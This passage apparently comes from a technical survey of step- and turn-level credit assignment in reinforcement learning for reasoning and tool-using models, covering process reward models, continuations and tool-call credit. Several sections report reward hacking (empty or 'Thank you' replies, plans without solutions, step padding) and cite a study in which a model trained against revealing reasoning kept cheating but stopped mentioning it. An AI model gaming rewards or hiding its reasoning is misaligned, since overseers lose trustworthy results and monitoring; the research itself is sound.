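The coding results were stronger. SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as GRPO, although the training portion of the run took about 1.5 times as long. The evaluation used the training problems, with some of the checks held back.

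Restarting from failures also makes advantage collapse more common. During the coding run, all four continuations had the same outcome in 65% to 88% of the restarted groups, compared with 31% to 66% of the ordinary ones. Most restarted groups therefore provided no training signal, though the share that didn't fell as the model got better at recovering from its mistakes.

### Continuations on video questions

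Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, apply the idea to video. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite the reasoning examples from Video-R1 with tags around each step, and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 19,000 of the results. They then ran reinforcement learning on 1,250 questions, with four answers to each. For every answer, the model writes four continuations after each of up to six steps, and the share of correct ones is the step's score $c_i$. The process reward for an answer with $K$ steps is the average score:

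$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{\min(K,6)} \sum_{i=1}^{\min(K,6)} c_i$$

This formula combines the step scores into one reward per answer, so all the tokens still share one advantage. In the miscounting answer, the three steps before the final answer score 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, for an average of 0.42, and the flour sentence gets the same advantage as the miscount.

Each score is also a value rather than a change in value, so a step can earn credit that belongs to an earlier one. A threshold makes this worse. If an answer's average score is below 0.5, a penalty replaces the process reward. When training uses only the process reward, this penalty cancels a small bonus for writing more steps, leaving the answer with just its formatting reward. The miscounting answer falls below the threshold. If the model repeated the position of the flour as an extra step, the scores would be 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and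 0.25, and the answer would pass with an average of 0.5. The six-step limit restricts this padding but doesn't prevent it.

The threshold also removes the signal from hard questions. If none of the four answers reaches an average of 0.5, their rewards can differ only because of formatting, even if one answer got much further than the others.

Wu and colleagues compared three mixtures of rewards, all starting from the same fine-tuned model:

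| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 62.89 | 65.60 | 25.20 | 71.50 | 56.30 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.78 | 64.48 | 23.57 | 68.50 | 53.83 |
| Outcome reward only | 60.78 | 67.36 | 27.86 | 74.20 | 57.55 |
| Outcome and process rewards | 61.67 | 67.52 | 27.86 | 74.60 | 57.91 |
| Process reward only | 63.33 | 68.48 | 31.67 | 75.40 | 59.72 |

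The process reward alone beat the outcome reward on all four benchmarks, by an average of 2.2 points. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score by 2.5 points, so part of each gain from reinforcement learning only reversed that drop. On Video-MMMU, the best version scored just 0.4 points above the original model.

The process reward probably improves results by comparing whole answers better. It draws on up to 24 continuations instead of one final answer, so a lucky guess counts for less, and two answers that both pass the threshold can still get different rewards. The improvement can't come from separating good steps from bad ones within an answer, because all the tokens in an answer share an advantage. The same continuations would also support VinePPO's step credit with almost no extra computation, since the trainer would only have to subtract each score from the next and estimate one starting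 value per question.

### What the continuations cost

With four answers, six steps and four continuations per step, one question requires up to

$$4 \times 6 \times 4 = 96$$

extra generations, on top of the original four. The later continuations are short because most of the answer is already there. If the steps are equally long, the 96 continuations together contain about as much text as 40 full answers, or ten times as much as the original four.

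With that budget, a trainer could give ordinary GRPO 44 answers per question. The variance of the gradient estimate would then be about 11 times smaller, and for a question with a 10% success rate, the chance of advantage collapse would fall from 66% to 1%. This comparison somewhat favors GRPO, because the model would also have to train on the extra answers, whereas it only has to generate the continuations used for scoring. Even so, the comparison would show whether the continuations are worth the computation, and the *ProcessThinker* experiments don't include it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for the continuations can cancel out the benefit of needing less data.

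Long answers require far more sampling. Sampling $M$ continuations after each of $K$ equal steps produces about $M(K-1)/2$ times as much text as the answer. For a 10,000-token answer with 100 steps and four continuations per step, that is nearly 2 million tokens. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their tests on long reasoning because it requires so much sampling. One alternative is to train a separate model to predict the values.

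All 100 generations for a video question also start from the same visual input, so software can avoid repeating much of the work. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyVideoR1* that existing training software decoded and prepared the same video up to three times per training step. Storing the decoded, resized frames, which take up about 360 megabytes for 256 frames, made training 1.47 times as fast. The vision encoder still has to process the stored frames.

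*Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) goes further by storing the encoder's output and reusing it for every rollout. For *ProcessThinker*'s 100 generations, the encoder would run once per question instead of up to 100 times. Stored frames remain usable throughout training, but the encoder's output has to be recomputed whenever an update changes the encoder.

With either kind of storage, the language model must still process the visual tokens for each generation. For a 64-frame clip and a Qwen3 model, 100 generations would process about 700,000 visual tokens in total before producing any text. Software can avoid most of this processing by also storing the language model's internal results for the shared part of the input, as the tree method TreePO does for shared openings. The model must still generate each continuation one token at a time, and no cache reduces that computation.

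## Learned models that score reasoning steps

A trainer can avoid sampling continuations for every step by training a second model to score the steps. The second model takes the question, the images and the text so far as input, and can score every step of an answer in one pass. It can be a value function, which predicts how likely the model being trained is to reach a correct answer from each point, or a process reward model (PRM), which scores the quality of the step itself, such as whether a statement is true and follows from what came before. A general language model prompted to act as a judge can also score steps the way a PRM does.

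A value function and a process reward model (PRM) can score the same step differently. After a rollout misidentifies the sugar as the flour, the value function may still predict some chance of success, but a good PRM marks that step as wrong.

### Predicting success at every token

PPO turns a value function's predictions into token advantages with a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used to train simulated robots to walk and run. It starts from the change in value across each token, as in VinePPO's step credit but with predicted values:

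$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes from the token to the end of the answer, with less weight on later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can stay at 1. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights shrink. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the change in predicted value from before the token to after it. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value predicted before the token.

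For the rollout that places the flour correctly but misses an egg, take the earlier values of 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 as the predictions, and treat each step as a single action:

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the flour at 1:40 | +0.25 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Counts two eggs, missing one | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.75 |
| States that the egg before the flour doesn't count | 0 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
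| Answers "two" | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The first column separates the flour sentence from the miscount, but only because the predictions are accurate. The last column is right on average no matter how bad the predictions are, but it is much noisier. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

In a language model, the weights shrink with every token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, the final reward has a direct weight of 0.6% on a token 100 places before the end. Almost all the credit in a 10,000-token answer therefore depends on the value network's predictions.

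*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies least on the predictions of PPO's value network. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that values are especially hard to predict in long reasoning because a model that checks its work may contradict what it wrote at the start. This fits the *VinePPO* experiments, in which the value network ranked possible next steps little better than chance.

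Zhang concludes from such problems that value functions, PRMs and judges give only a proxy for credit unless they are calibrated against actual continuations or interventions.

### Where the labels come from

A PRM learns from solutions with a label on each step. Human annotators labelled an early dataset of this kind, PRM800K, for text mathematics. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one for questions about images, using continuations instead of annotators. They sampled four solutions per question, split each into at most 12 steps, and had a model write 16 continuations from every step. This produced about 400,000 solutions with 2 million labelled steps, which implies some 32 million continuations. Unlike the sampling in VinePPO, this sampling is done only once.

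A step counts as correct if at least one of its 16 continuations reaches the right answer. This threshold is very lenient. If each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering from a mistake, the mistaken step is still labeled correct 56% of the time. On a question with four options, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, it is labeled correct 99% of the time. Only about 10% of the steps were labeled incorrect. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, but it produced a worse PRM.

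The PRM, which has 8 billion parameters, receives the image, the question and the steps in order, and learns to predict a plus or a minus after each step. It scores a step by the probability of a plus and an answer by the average of its step scores. Because the labels come from continuations, the PRM is closer to a coarse value function than to a measure of whether each statement is true.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on whether each step raised or lowered the success rate. It was worse at both choosing answers and finding mistakes, which they attribute to noisy labels. With 16 continuations on each side of a step and success rates near 50%, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.18, larger than the effect of most steps. This noise makes a step's advantage, the change in success rate, harder to learn than its value. That is a problem for training because Jia, Rakhlin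 and Xie proved that rewarding the advantage is safe, while rewarding the value can lead to a worse policy.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes URSA, a training method for mathematics with diagrams that combines two sources of labels. The first is a set of about 553,000 wrong solutions, each with its first error located by binary search. If continuations from the middle step can still reach the correct answer, the search moves to the second half of the solution. Otherwise, it moves to the first half. A 12-step solution takes about four checks.

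The second source is a set of about 302,000 solutions with planted errors. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, describes the diagram, replaces a condition in a correct solution with one that is easily confused with it, and continues the solution from there. Every step from the error onwards gets a negative label. Labels based on continuations would often miss errors like these. In the cooking video, a quarter of the continuations still succeed after the model mistakes the sugar for the flour, so VisualPRM's rule would label that step correct.

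Both sources improved accuracy. When the PRM chose the best of 32 answers on MathVerse, accuracy was 55.0% with both, 53.9% without the planted errors, and 53.0% without the located ones.

*VRPRM* (2025) presents a multimodal process reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores, and *PaLMR* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that agrees with prepared facts about the image.

### Choosing answers and training on the scores

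Most of the evidence for multimodal PRMs comes from tests in which a model generates several complete answers and the PRM selects the one it scores highest. With eight answers per question, VisualPRM raised six models' average scores across seven benchmarks by 3.7 to 8.9 points. InternVL2.5-8B's average rose from 32.8% to 41.2%.

Little of that gain comes from the step labels. Wang and colleagues trained another scorer on nearly the same data, with each solution merged into a single step. For InternVL2.5-8B, this scorer came within 1.5 points of the PRM, and taking the most common answer came within 2.4. With 128 candidate answers, the PRM's lead grew to 4.3 points over the single-step scorer and 3.1 over taking the most common answer.

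Finding individual mistakes is harder than scoring whole answers. Wang and colleagues had people label 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions and measured macro F1, which averages the scores for identifying correct and incorrect steps. VisualPRM scored 62.0, compared with 50.0 for random guessing. Averaging over many steps can turn weak judgments into a useful score for a whole answer, but step-level credit uses each judgment separately.

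The scorer's mistakes also do more harm in training than in selection. In selection, the answers are written before they are scored, so a mistake leads to at most one bad choice. In training, the model changes towards whatever scores well, including text that the scorer overrates. A milder form of this problem appears in selection too. InternVL2.5-8B did worse when the whole-answer scorer selected from 128 answers than from 64, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the scorer overrates.

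The URSA experiments tested the same PRM for selecting answers and for training. When the PRM selected from only four answers, accuracy on MathVerse rose from 45.7% to 53.3%. The experiments also tested two ways of using its scores in GRPO. One added the average step score to the outcome reward, and the other gave each step its own score as well as the outcome reward. Both led to lower test accuracy than ordinary GRPO.

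Answers also became shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers attribute this to the labels, which mark every step after the first error in a wrong solution as negative, so the PRM learned to give late steps low scores and the model learned to stop early.

Their remedy uses the PRM only to lower the reward for some correct answers. If the score falls by more than 30% from one step to the next, a correct answer earns 0.5 instead of 1. Wrong answers still earn 0. Suppose the score falls this much in the lucky rollout that mistook the sugar for the flour, one of three correct answers in a group of eight. Its advantage falls from +1.29 to +0.44, and the other two correct answers rise to +1.60. All the tokens in the lucky rollout still get positive credit, but much less than before.

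With the same data and number of rollouts, this method improved on the starting model by an average of 6.8% in relative terms, compared with 3.1% for ordinary GRPO. But it needs careful tuning. Reducing the reward for questionable answers to 0 lowered the average over six benchmarks from 58.2% to 56.3%, which would erase most of its lead over GRPO.

### Why summing the scores goes wrong

When a process reward model (PRM) gives each step a reward, the standard approach credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum of those rewards.

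Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to good steps and negative scores to bad ones, and scores the miscounting rollout like this:

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to find the flour, then count | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Places the flour at 1:40 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Counts two eggs, missing one | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Answers "two" | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

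With the sum, the plan gets positive credit although the answer is wrong. A second planning step at the start, also worth +0.8, would get +1.4. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing more plans, and raise it further by never starting to count. Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour in models that learned to discuss a problem without solving it.

With the minimum, the worst step sets the credit for itself and everything before it, and later steps get zero. More planning adds nothing, since the minimum can't exceed the lowest score. In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation, which multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

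$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

Summing these adjusted scores gives almost the same credits as the table when $T$ is 0.1, the value in the experiments.

The drawback of using the minimum is that credit becomes somewhat less precise. The flour sentence gets the same −0.6 as the miscount, even though the PRM scored it +0.7. Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that the earlier steps led to the worst one. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the same credit, which is a compromise between separate credit for each step and GRPO's single number for the whole response.

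It also leaves in place the incentive to stop after the plan, because a response that contains only the plan scores at least +0.8, more than one that tries to count and fails.

Cheng and colleagues trained text models on mathematics using a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K. When they used the sum of the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum instead, without a verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when trained on the verifier alone, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

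The PRM-only run then failed at step 270. The process rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and the model began to produce empty replies or ones such as "Thank you." The PRM scores each step without information about whether anything follows, and it gave these harmless fragments high scores. Every run without a verifier ended in reward hacking.

The choice of baseline created another way to exploit the reward. When Cheng and colleagues compared each step's score with the average step score of the other answers, answers with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write its whole answer as a single step.

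Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and gave the best average accuracy, 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over the other versions came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined version averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the verifier-only version. The evidence for combining the two rewards is stronger on the study's two other models, where the combined version led by about three points with AMC23 excluded.

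### Letting the verifier decide first

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses PRM scores only when every answer in a group is wrong and the verifier therefore provides no signal. It applies ordinary GRPO to groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Groups in which every answer is correct still produce no reward-based update.

Groups in which every sampled answer is wrong are common. On the MATH training set, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters produced no correct answer for 45.6% of problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data with GRPO.

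For these groups, VeriGate adds up the PRM scores from each step to the end of the answer and normalises the totals over all the steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in answer $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage.

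Cheng and colleagues blame this kind of sum for reward hacking. It can also give earlier steps higher advantages than equally good later ones. For example, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and every answer has four steps that all score 0.5, the totals from each step onward are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The first step then gets an advantage of +1.34 and the last gets −1.34.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every total, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They present this as protection against stylistic tricks that raise the PRM's scores everywhere. But a trick that adds the same amount to every step score raises the totals of early steps more than those of later steps, so the proof doesn't cover it.

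They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| One PRM score per answer, no verifier | 10.0 |
| One PRM score per answer, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit, no verifier | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without adding up later scores | 25.3 |
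| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to all-wrong groups made by far the largest difference. Once that restriction was in place, step-level credit added only 1.1 points over a single score per answer, and Dr. GRPO came close to VeriGate without any PRM. Most of VeriGate's lead over GRPO also comes from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. (The 20% and 12% improvements that Agrawal and colleagues report are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark.)

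They also used a second PRM to check for reward hacking. The model trained on whole-answer PRM scores averaged 0.51 with the PRM used to train it but only 0.03 with the independent one. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its score depended less on the quirks of one PRM. Both models received almost the same very low reward from the verifier, 0.017 and 0.016, so the steps that the independent PRM scored higher had not yet led to more correct answers.

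### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A verifier also rewards correct answers that contradict the reasoning before them. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that derives −11 but writes 10 as its final answer. The correct answer is 10, so RLVR reinforces the whole response.

They measure how often this happens by having a language model read each response, work out what conclusion the reasoning supports and compare it with the final answer. Their main metric, reliability-conditioned accuracy, counts only the correct answers that pass this check:

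$$\text{reliability-conditioned accuracy} = \text{accuracy} - \text{share correct but inconsistent}$$

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image questions with four kinds of reward, then tested each version on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| RLVR | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
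| RLVR with a PRM | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| RLVR with a judge scoring each answer | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| RLVR with a judge ranking the correct answers | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but the share of responses that were correct but inconsistent rose by 4.5 points, so the share that were both correct and consistent barely changed. That last share had been higher earlier in training, at about 51% between steps 20 and 30. Among all responses, right or wrong, the inconsistent share grew from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

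The best method, Groupwise Ranking Reward, gives the judge all the correct answers in a group at once and has it rank them, with ties allowed. If there are $n$ correct answers, and answer $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $c_i$, its score is

$$\tilde s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac12 c_i}{n-1}$$

Training subtracts the average of these scores from each one and adds the result to the outcome reward. This redistributes reward among correct answers according to their ranking without changing their total, and wrong answers still earn zero.

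In the egg example, one of the three correct answers comes from a proper count, one from two errors that cancel, and one from a guess. The judge receives only text, so it can't detect that the second answer mistook the sugar for the flour. If it ranks the first two equal and the guess last, their scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the final rewards are 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5. In a group of eight, the guess loses most of its credit, with an advantage of +0.24, but the answer that misread the video gets +1.65, the same as the proper count.

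The ranking also provides a signal when all eight answers are correct, a case that VeriGate does not address. It takes one call to the judge per group instead of one per answer. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging on the same responses, the reward varied less with ranking (a variance of 0.016) than with separate scores (0.026).

Because a language model supplies both the reward and the metric, training could improve the metric by teaching the model to write text that judges rate as consistent. But accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge, was also 2.3 points higher than with RLVR alone. Neither measure shows whether the reasoning describes the image correctly.

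The PRM did worst on the main metric. It kept inconsistency low but lost almost all of RLVR's gain in accuracy, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the model's responses had drifted too far from the PRM's training data. They tested only one PRM and added its average step score to the outcome reward at full weight, so the experiment doesn't rule out more careful uses.

Rewarding the reasoning text can also make it less useful for monitoring a model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained heavily against reasoning that revealed cheating still cheated but no longer mentioned it.

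### DeepSeek's objections to PRMs

The success of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 led many developers to train with verifiers alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the original report's reasons for abandoning PRMs: general reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, intermediate claims are hard to check, and a learned scorer leads to reward hacking and needs retraining.

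A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* extends the objection to all neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that score only the outcome. The developers did use such models to train for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. (Another way to limit exposure is to let the process reward decay during training, which *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* tested on video-editing agents.)

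Some of these objections have weakened. Tags and tool calls now mark the boundaries of segments and turns, and continuations and planted errors provide millions of labels. The judgments are still unreliable (VisualPRM scored 62). The main progress has been in limiting the damage from bad scores, by using scores only to rank or question correct answers, or to distinguish between answers that are all wrong.

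None of these experiments retrained the PRM as the model changed, although Cheng and colleagues consider it essential to update the two in turn. The runs were also short. VeriGate's main runs lasted 900 steps with answers of up to 512 tokens and 800 steps with answers of up to 2,048, whereas DeepSeek's first reasoning model trained for 10,400 steps with answers of up to 65,536 tokens. PURE's PRM-only run broke down after 270 steps, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a gate or a ranking would hold up at DeepSeek's scale.

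## Credit for each turn when a model uses tools

When a model can fetch frames, zoom in, search the web or click, its answer depends heavily on material it didn't write. Suppose the cooking video lasts an hour and the model sees only the frames it requests. In one rollout, it searches for the flour, requests the two minutes that follow, and receives frames showing all three later eggs. It then miscounts them and answers "two". If three of the eight rollouts in the group are correct, GRPO gives the search and the frame request the same advantage as the miscount, −0.77.

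The returned frames get no credit, and training has to leave them out of the update. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on five visual tasks, including box-pushing puzzles and robot control. A version of PPO that also trained on the observation tokens averaged 0.26 out of 1, while their basic version, which masks those tokens, averaged 0.76. They attribute the failure to the missing mask.

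Observations also add randomness. The same web search may return a useful page one time and nothing the next, so the change in value from before a call to after its observation depends partly on chance. Over many rollouts this randomness averages out, leaving the advantage of the call.

A turn is a natural unit for this measurement because its reasoning, tool name and arguments together produce one observation. The tokens in a turn don't all matter equally, though. In a zoom request, for example, the coordinates matter far more than the brackets around them.

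### Rewarding progress

Return decomposition spreads a delayed reward over the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's final return, then divides the predicted return among the steps. If finding the flour raises the prediction from 0.4 to 0.7, that step can receive 0.3 without waiting for the answer. In one artificial task, delaying the reward five times as long left RUDDER's learning time almost unchanged but increased that of a Monte Carlo method, which learns from complete returns, nearly sevenfold. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a more direct approach that fits step rewards by least squares, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also do.

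Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, adds a reward for progress to the task's own reward. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising a state is, and pays the agent for changes in it. With no discounting, the added rewards over $T$ turns sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

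Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Because of this telescoping sum, the model gets no extra reward for losing progress and regaining it. Suppose the potential is 0.7 when the model has the flour in view and 0.4 when it doesn't. Finding the flour, losing it and finding it again earns 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3, the same as finding it once. If the trainer rewarded only increases, the model would earn an extra 0.3 each time it lost the flour and found it again.

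If the designer also sets the potential of every finished trajectory to zero, the added rewards sum to the same total for all rollouts of a question, so they can't change which behaviour is best. Otherwise the model can still gain by ending in a state with a high potential, but not by taking detours on the way there.

### Measuring progress by the answer's probability

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer, which the trainer knows, to compute the potential of a half-finished search. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable that answer is, given the transcript so far. *TRACE* tests the method only on text search.

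Let $S_k$ be the transcript after $k$ tool calls and $y^*$ the correct answer. The frozen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the answer an average log-probability per token of

$$\bar\ell_k=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*_t\mid S_k,y^*_{<t})$$

This number is zero if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. TRACE turns it into a remaining gap $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.1$ in training, and defines the value of the transcript as

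$$V(S_k)=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k}$$

The credit for the next call is the change in this value, $\log(d_k/d_{k+1})$. Because the credit depends on the ratio of the two gaps, the same absolute gain in log-probability gives more credit when the model is close to the answer. A call that raises the log-probability from −5.1 to −5.0 receives a credit of 0.02, while one that raises it from −0.2 to −0.1 receives 0.41.

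A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes likely only when the model opens one of them. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Here is how this could work for the egg question, if the frozen model starts by giving "three" a probability of 14%:

| Call | Probability of "three" afterwards | Credit for the call alone | Credit averaged over three calls |
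|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the flour | 22% | +0.27 | +0.55 |
| Requests the same frames again | 22% | 0 | +0.74 |
| Requests the next two minutes | 82% | +1.67 | +1.67 |

The credits in the third column add up to 1.95 (before rounding). This total depends only on the first and last probabilities, so the repeated request gets no credit. Averaging loses this property, and the repeated request gets more credit than finding the flour because it comes just before the breakthrough. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the telescoping is exact only for the one-call credit, and describe the averaging as a deliberate trade-off.

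Training multiplies the turn credit by 0.2 and adds it to GRPO's usual advantage. The last three calls also get an extra, discounted share of that advantage. With these weights, the final call in the table would get −0.69 in a failed rollout where GRPO alone gives −0.77, so training would still discourage even an excellent call, though slightly less.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, eight rollouts per question and up to 60 tool calls per rollout. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO that computes its probability ratio over whole answers. The scores are percentages, and the averages cover BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed collection of documents, and three benchmarks on the open web:

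| Training | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the outcome reward, but TRACE still beats GRPO by an average of about five points at both model sizes. With the smaller model, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 32.4% when the credit was the raw change in log-probability and 35.5% when it was the log-ratio. Looking further ahead than the main setting reduced accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO, and giving the turn credit too much weight also lowered accuracy. Each of these ablations was a single training run.

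Crediting a call with its own change in value is exact only if that value tracks the real chance of success, and the frozen model's log-probability is only a proxy for that chance. A model might earn credit by listing many candidate answers in its reasoning, or by opening a page that happens to contain the word "three". The outcome reward limits this problem. Tao and colleagues also doubt that the measure suits tasks with long or open-ended outputs, such as a patch to several code files.

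*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) takes the signal for each turn from a teacher, which is a copy of the model that receives a description of a useful skill. The method sums the differences between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the model assign to the turn's tokens, and uses the total to update a running belief. These updates change the size of the turn's advantage but not its sign. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD reached 89.1% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation.

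### Finding the same call in other rollouts

If a failed rollout and a successful one make the same call, the trainer can compare them without estimating values. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) do this in *TAPO* for agents that use reverse image search, web search and zoom to answer questions about images. They assume that a call's arguments largely determine how useful it is. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the calls in failed rollouts matched a call in a successful rollout.

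The matching follows simple rules. All image searches for a question count as the same call, because the tool takes no arguments. Zooms match if their boxes overlap enough, and web searches if their wording is similar. A matched call in a failed rollout with advantage $\hat A$ then gets

$$A_{\text{call}}=\min\big(\hat A+\beta\cdot\text{sim}\cdot\text{sup}\cdot\bar A^{+},\;0\big)$$

where sim is the similarity, sup is the share of successful rollouts that made such a call, $\bar A^{+}$ is the average advantage of the matching successful calls, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. TAPO leaves the penalty alone if sim × sup is below 0.5, or below 1 for image searches. The cap at zero means that no call in a failed rollout gets positive credit.

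In one of the paper's examples, the model must identify the company that operates a ferry, and zooming in on the hull reveals a web address. Suppose a failed rollout zooms in there but names the wrong company, while two of the group's three successful rollouts zoom in on nearly the same place, with a similarity of 0.8. At $\beta=0.25$, the penalty on the failed rollout's zoom shrinks from −0.77 to −0.60.

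GRPO penalizes a tool call in failed rollouts, which Dong and colleagues call a bias because the penalty ignores the successes that the same call can lead to. But GRPO also reinforces the call in the group's successful rollouts. If all eight rollouts begin with an image search and three succeed, the search's three positive advantages and five negative ones add up to zero. That is reasonable, since the group contains no evidence about what happens without the search. TAPO reduces the five penalties to −0.45 each and leaves the positive advantages unchanged, so the search's average advantage is +0.20. In effect, TAPO adds a bonus for calls that are common in successful rollouts.

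Image searches probably get most of this bonus, because sim × sup was typically 0.05–0.15 for zooms and 0.15–0.35 for web searches, well below the threshold of 0.5.

The bonus may still be useful. Under GRPO, the model made fewer tool calls as training went on, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the penalties on useful calls. TAPO counteracted this decline. Adding it to GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average accuracy on seven search benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.6%, and adding it to either of two related algorithms raised accuracy by 2.7 points. A stronger correction, with $\beta=0.8$, reached 61.2%. The matching took only 0.06% of the training time.

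Removing the factor sup at $\beta=1$ lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 55.0%, below GRPO's. The correction therefore helps only when the call is common among the successes. The experiments don't include a plain bonus for image searches, so they don't show how much the matching itself contributes.

### Crediting the pages that a call brings back

Pang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ICA*, compare what the calls return instead of their arguments. Their agent searches the web and reads pages as screenshots, which preserve tables, pictures and layout. For each page $e$ that appears in a group, ICA computes

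$$\Delta_e=P(\text{success}\mid e\text{ found})-P(\text{success}\mid e\text{ not found})$$

and selects the pages in the top 10% that have a positive difference, ranking search results and opened pages separately. A turn earns 1 if it brought back at least one selected page and 0 otherwise, and ICA normalises these rewards separately for each tool. The outcome reward applies only to the final answer. A wrong answer costs less after a longer rollout, so that the model isn't discouraged from searching thoroughly.

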